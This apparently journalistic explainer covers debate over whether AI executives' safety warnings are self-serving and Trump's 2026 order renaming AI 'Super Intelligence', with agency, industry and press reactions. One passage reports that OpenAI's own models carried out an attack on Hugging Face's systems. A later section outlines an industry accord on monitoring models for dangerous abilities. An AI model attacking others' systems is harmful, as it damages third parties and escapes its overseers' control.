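It is harder to see what the employees gave up. Guggenheim (2026) noted in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, two weeks before the letter, that many workers at OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars or more. A real slowdown might reduce that wealth, but signing a request for tools did not. Coxon, who did give up his job, wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, those executives understate their fears in public, the opposite of what the critics allege.

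The industry was also divided. According to a September report by ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons. His chief scientist had signed the employees' letter. This disagreement fits Merchant's account, in which each story serves somebody: Trump's helps those who want no rules, and the executives' helps the companies already in front. Merchant may well be right, but if Amodei benefits from saying that a slowdown is necessary and Zuckerberg from saying that it isn't, we can't tell from their interests which of them is right.

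### A profitable statement can be true

The critics often confuse the claim that a speaker gains from a statement with the claim that the statement is false. A roofer gains from telling a customer that the roof leaks. The customer should get a second opinion, but would be foolish to conclude that the roof is sound.

A speaker's interests affect how much weight his statements deserve. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a catastrophic danger, and an executive would be 90 percent likely to warn of the danger if it were real and 80 percent likely to warn if it weren't, because warning benefits him. His warning should then raise the reader's estimate to about 11 percent. It is almost no evidence of danger, but it isn't a reason to lower the estimate.

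Suppose the speaker has little to gain, and would be 50 percent likely to warn if the danger were real but only 10 percent likely if it weren't. The same reader should then put the chance that the danger is real at about 36 percent. This is why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have no product to sell, matter to the dispute. O'Sullivan answers that universities want industry's money and that young researchers follow it into work on superintelligence. That may describe a doctoral student, but it poorly describes two Turing Award winners who established their careers long ago.

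Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. So readers can believe that the attack happened even if they distrust everything Altman and Amodei say about it. But they have to weigh Amodei's forecast when judging what the attack implies about a future swarm.

Lennard claims only that the executives' warnings are convenient, and says that speculating about what they believe would waste time. O'Sullivan is less careful when he argues that who gains from persuading people that AGI will arrive matters more than whether it will. If a machine that could escape human control were a few years away, it would be important to know that it was coming.

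The mistake doesn't undermine his proposals, because they don't depend on the answer. He wants workers to have a say in the software that manages them, citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses such as facial recognition, and public or cooperative ownership of some computing power. He would also consider requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it, and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. This is close to what Amodei asks for, but the two differ over who decides. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", but his three steps involve only companies, evaluators and governments.

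## The order to rename artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the US executive branch to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. The term already referred to a hypothetical machine far cleverer than any person. Companies, campaigners and forecasters had competed for years over how to describe AI, and Trump tried to settle the matter by renaming it.

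### From a UN speech to an order

Trump promoted the new name in the speech to the UN General Assembly in which he also rejected global control of AI. He complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Some accounts date the speech to 23 September, the day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the term at the Security Council. But a photograph in Walker (2026), *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, shows Trump addressing the General Assembly on 22 September.

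He also held a poll on X. The other choices included "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026).

On the morning of 29 September, Trump launched America.gov, a portal that answers questions about government services using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," he said at the launch. He then hosted nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI, and signed the order a few hours later. There is no indication in the reports that the executives attended the signing or that any of them had asked for the change.

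### What the order says

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order in full. The order's stated reason for the change is that today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", so the old name understates what they do. Agencies must use the new terms in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old ones in any applicable setting.

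The order has large exceptions. It applies only to "non-statutory" documents, so every law that mentions artificial intelligence keeps that term. Agencies don't have to alter existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical records. The order doesn't bind companies, newspapers or the public, and it contains no penalties.

The order's stated reason for the new name concerns the most advanced systems, but its definition undercuts that reason by covering all artificial intelligence. For now, "Super Intelligence" means the same thing as "artificial intelligence" does in federal law. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains. A spam filter, for example, falls under the definition because it predicts whether a message is junk.

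Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a better legal definition. Kratsios had to say in the proposal whether the new definition should widen or replace the old one, and which laws would need amending. Only Congress could put the new definition into effect, but doing so could change which products fall under existing laws. Mondaq's analysis adds that the proposal could arguably include a clause overriding state laws on AI.

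No proposal seems to have become public by early December. The order doesn't specify whether the proposal must be made public, so Kratsios may have missed the deadline or met it privately. On 6 December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that people were still confused about what the term meant.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

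Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out the clash of meanings six days before Trump signed the order. The clash could matter a lot if, for example, a senator proposed a one-line law, "No company may build or operate a superintelligence", without defining "superintelligence".

| System | Established meaning | The order's current definition | A new definition limited to the most advanced systems |
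|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| The best chatbots of 2026 | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| A machine far better than people at nearly everything | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The bill would not shut down anything that exists today if "superintelligence" keeps its established meaning, but under the order's definition it would shut down most of the software industry and America.gov.

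A court would be unlikely to choose the second reading, since the order leaves statutes alone and a president can't redefine Congress's words. A careful senator would include a definition anyway. The confusion is more likely to do harm in the public argument, before any court sees the bill. An opponent could say that the senator wants to ban SI, the technology that helps people find out about their passports, and the government's own vocabulary would support that use of the term. If the senator replied that superintelligence doesn't exist yet, anyone who had read a federal website that autumn might think she was badly informed.

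People who warn about machines beyond human control therefore lose a convenient word for them. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that leaders must not hand society over to AI. In the government's usage, superintelligence already existed by 29 September at the latest. The two terms sound the same in speech. The capital letters and space in "Super Intelligence" might distinguish them in writing, but the Federal Trade Commission soon wrote the government's term as one word in a press release.

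### Agencies mostly comply

By December federal agencies had largely switched to the new name, according to 72News, a Russian site relaying a report in *The Atlantic*. The Departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security had rewritten their websites, though traces of the old name remained, and the Pentagon had renamed its AI office. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported a cable that extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles. The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centres.

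Officials found it harder to change their everyday speech and writing. A day after the order, the Pentagon used the old terminology to announce a new project, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview that week. Trump said it in an interview in October. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) about the change appeared on a web page whose menu listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's priorities.

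The most widely mocked example of compliance came on 13 November, after a telecommunications failure grounded flights across the country. A reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be involved, and he answered, “We call it ‘SI’ around here, remember.” The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag* described this as a scolding. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, also criticized the campaign but thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

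### Companies, politicians and the press mostly don't

Outside the agencies, even Trump's allies were slow to adopt the new name. The *Washington Post* found that only one in 12 online posts about AI by Republican politicians used his term, according to *The Daily Beast*. Nearly all of those politicians had adopted "Gulf of America" when he renamed the Gulf of Mexico. One possible reason is that politicians rarely have to mention the gulf, while they often talk about AI and voters already have a name for it.

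Technology executives were also reluctant to use the new term. Newsroom America cites a CNBC analysis of third-quarter earnings calls, in which only Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk used it consistently. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, said "AI". Musk also promised to rename his company SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. Bloomberg was still calling it SpaceXAI in late November, but *The Atlantic*'s report, as relayed by 72News, describes the change as complete.

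This fits poorly with the idea that technology companies control the vocabulary of AI. They had an official invitation to call their products "Super Intelligence", but most did not use the term when speaking to investors. They may have worried about confusing investors or promising too much.

Most large American news organisations also kept the old name. The Associated Press style guide, which many newsrooms follow, still prescribes "artificial intelligence", according to Newsbeast, a Greek site relaying *Forbes*. On 27 October Trump attacked the *Wall Street Journal* for not switching, and a month later the Fox News host Shannon Bream. The conservative channel Newsmax hadn't adopted the term either, so not using it doesn't mean an outlet is hostile to Trump.

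Journalists have reason to fear the consequences of not using the new term. The White House barred the Associated Press from some events after it declined to adopt "Gulf of America". On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though he named no punishment. MIT Technology Review warned that the term could become a test of political loyalty.

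The order has no force abroad, but because of the State Department's cable, foreign governments will see the term in letters from American diplomats. The order's clearest effect overseas was on Slovenia, whose web addresses end in .si. People registered about 44,000 .si addresses in September, including 11,000 on the day after the order, up from fewer than 2,000 in August, according to Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper relaying the BBC. Most of the buyers were presumably betting that the name would catch on.

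### Accuracy or marketing?

The White House defends the name as accurate, arguing in a fact sheet that "artificial" implies mere imitation, while the new term "conveys the true capabilities" of the technology. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the name reflected AI's "full promise and opportunities".

The first argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "artificial", which can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or real but made by people, as in artificial light. Computer scientists have generally used it in the second sense, so it doesn't imply that the intelligence is fake. The second argument is close to an admission that the new name is advertising, because the word was chosen to convey promise. The order refers to "limitless opportunities" and doesn't mention risk.

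Many reporters treated the change as marketing. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg story, called it part of an attempt to improve the technology's poor reputation. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 percent of people wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In Entman's terms, the new name adds a favourable judgement to every sentence that uses it, including sentences about the technology's faults.

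The older name also began partly as a way to raise money, but it didn't claim that the field had already succeeded.

The marketing probably won't work. A grander name gives people who object to higher electricity bills or fear for their jobs no reason to change their minds. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that Trump floated the term to allay industry leaders' concerns about dangerous AI. If so, he picked the word those leaders use for the danger. He seemed to notice the problem in December, when he said of the technology, "Sometimes it might be too super."

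### The accord signed the same day

On the day of the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord has no legal force, but Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding".

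Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, sets out its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
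4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees everyone involved.

The third layer resembles the evaluators that Amodei proposed on 12 September. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, although that was the main subject of his essay.

Arnold & Porter warns that a company that breaks its promises could still face claims of deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it has misled investors. Customers might write the four layers into contracts, and courts might treat them as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed. The law firm advises such companies, so it has an interest in finding risks, but these are ordinary ways for voluntary standards to become binding. The accord also raises the possibility of eventually turning its steps into law.

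The accord also helped to spread the new term. Pichai signed a document about Super Intelligence, whatever Alphabet's executives told investors, and a newspaper that refuses the term still has to print it when it gives the accord's title. It also has to print the term when it names the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that failing to be first in the technology would increase its risks, especially from America's adversaries. He thus presented speed as the way to reduce the risks, whereas Amodei had proposed slowing down.

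### Can the government make the term compulsory?

On 28 November, the day Kratsios's 60 days ran out, Trump complained about Bream's programme in a post and said that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, "will soon be making that term mandatory". The SEC, however, regulates what companies tell investors, not what television hosts say. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details.

According to the Bloomberg story, the SEC could issue guidance or question companies whose filings used the old term. A binding rule would probably require the agency to weigh the costs to companies first, and could violate the constitutional right to free speech. 72News reports that an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the SEC couldn't force companies to use particular wording. William Birdthistle, who once ran the SEC's investment management division, said that even the agency's full powers wouldn't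 make companies comply. Such a rule would also conflict with the agency's job of stopping companies from exaggerating, because a company that makes spam filters would have to tell investors that it sells super intelligence.

Without a rule or a new law, the name depends heavily on Trump, and a later president could quickly revoke the order. The name may last longest in government paperwork. Arnold & Porter advises companies to word their proposals to agencies carefully, because the executive branch says it will not acknowledge the old term. A firm bidding for the detention centre contract therefore has a good reason to write "SI", even if its staff don't use the term in conversation.
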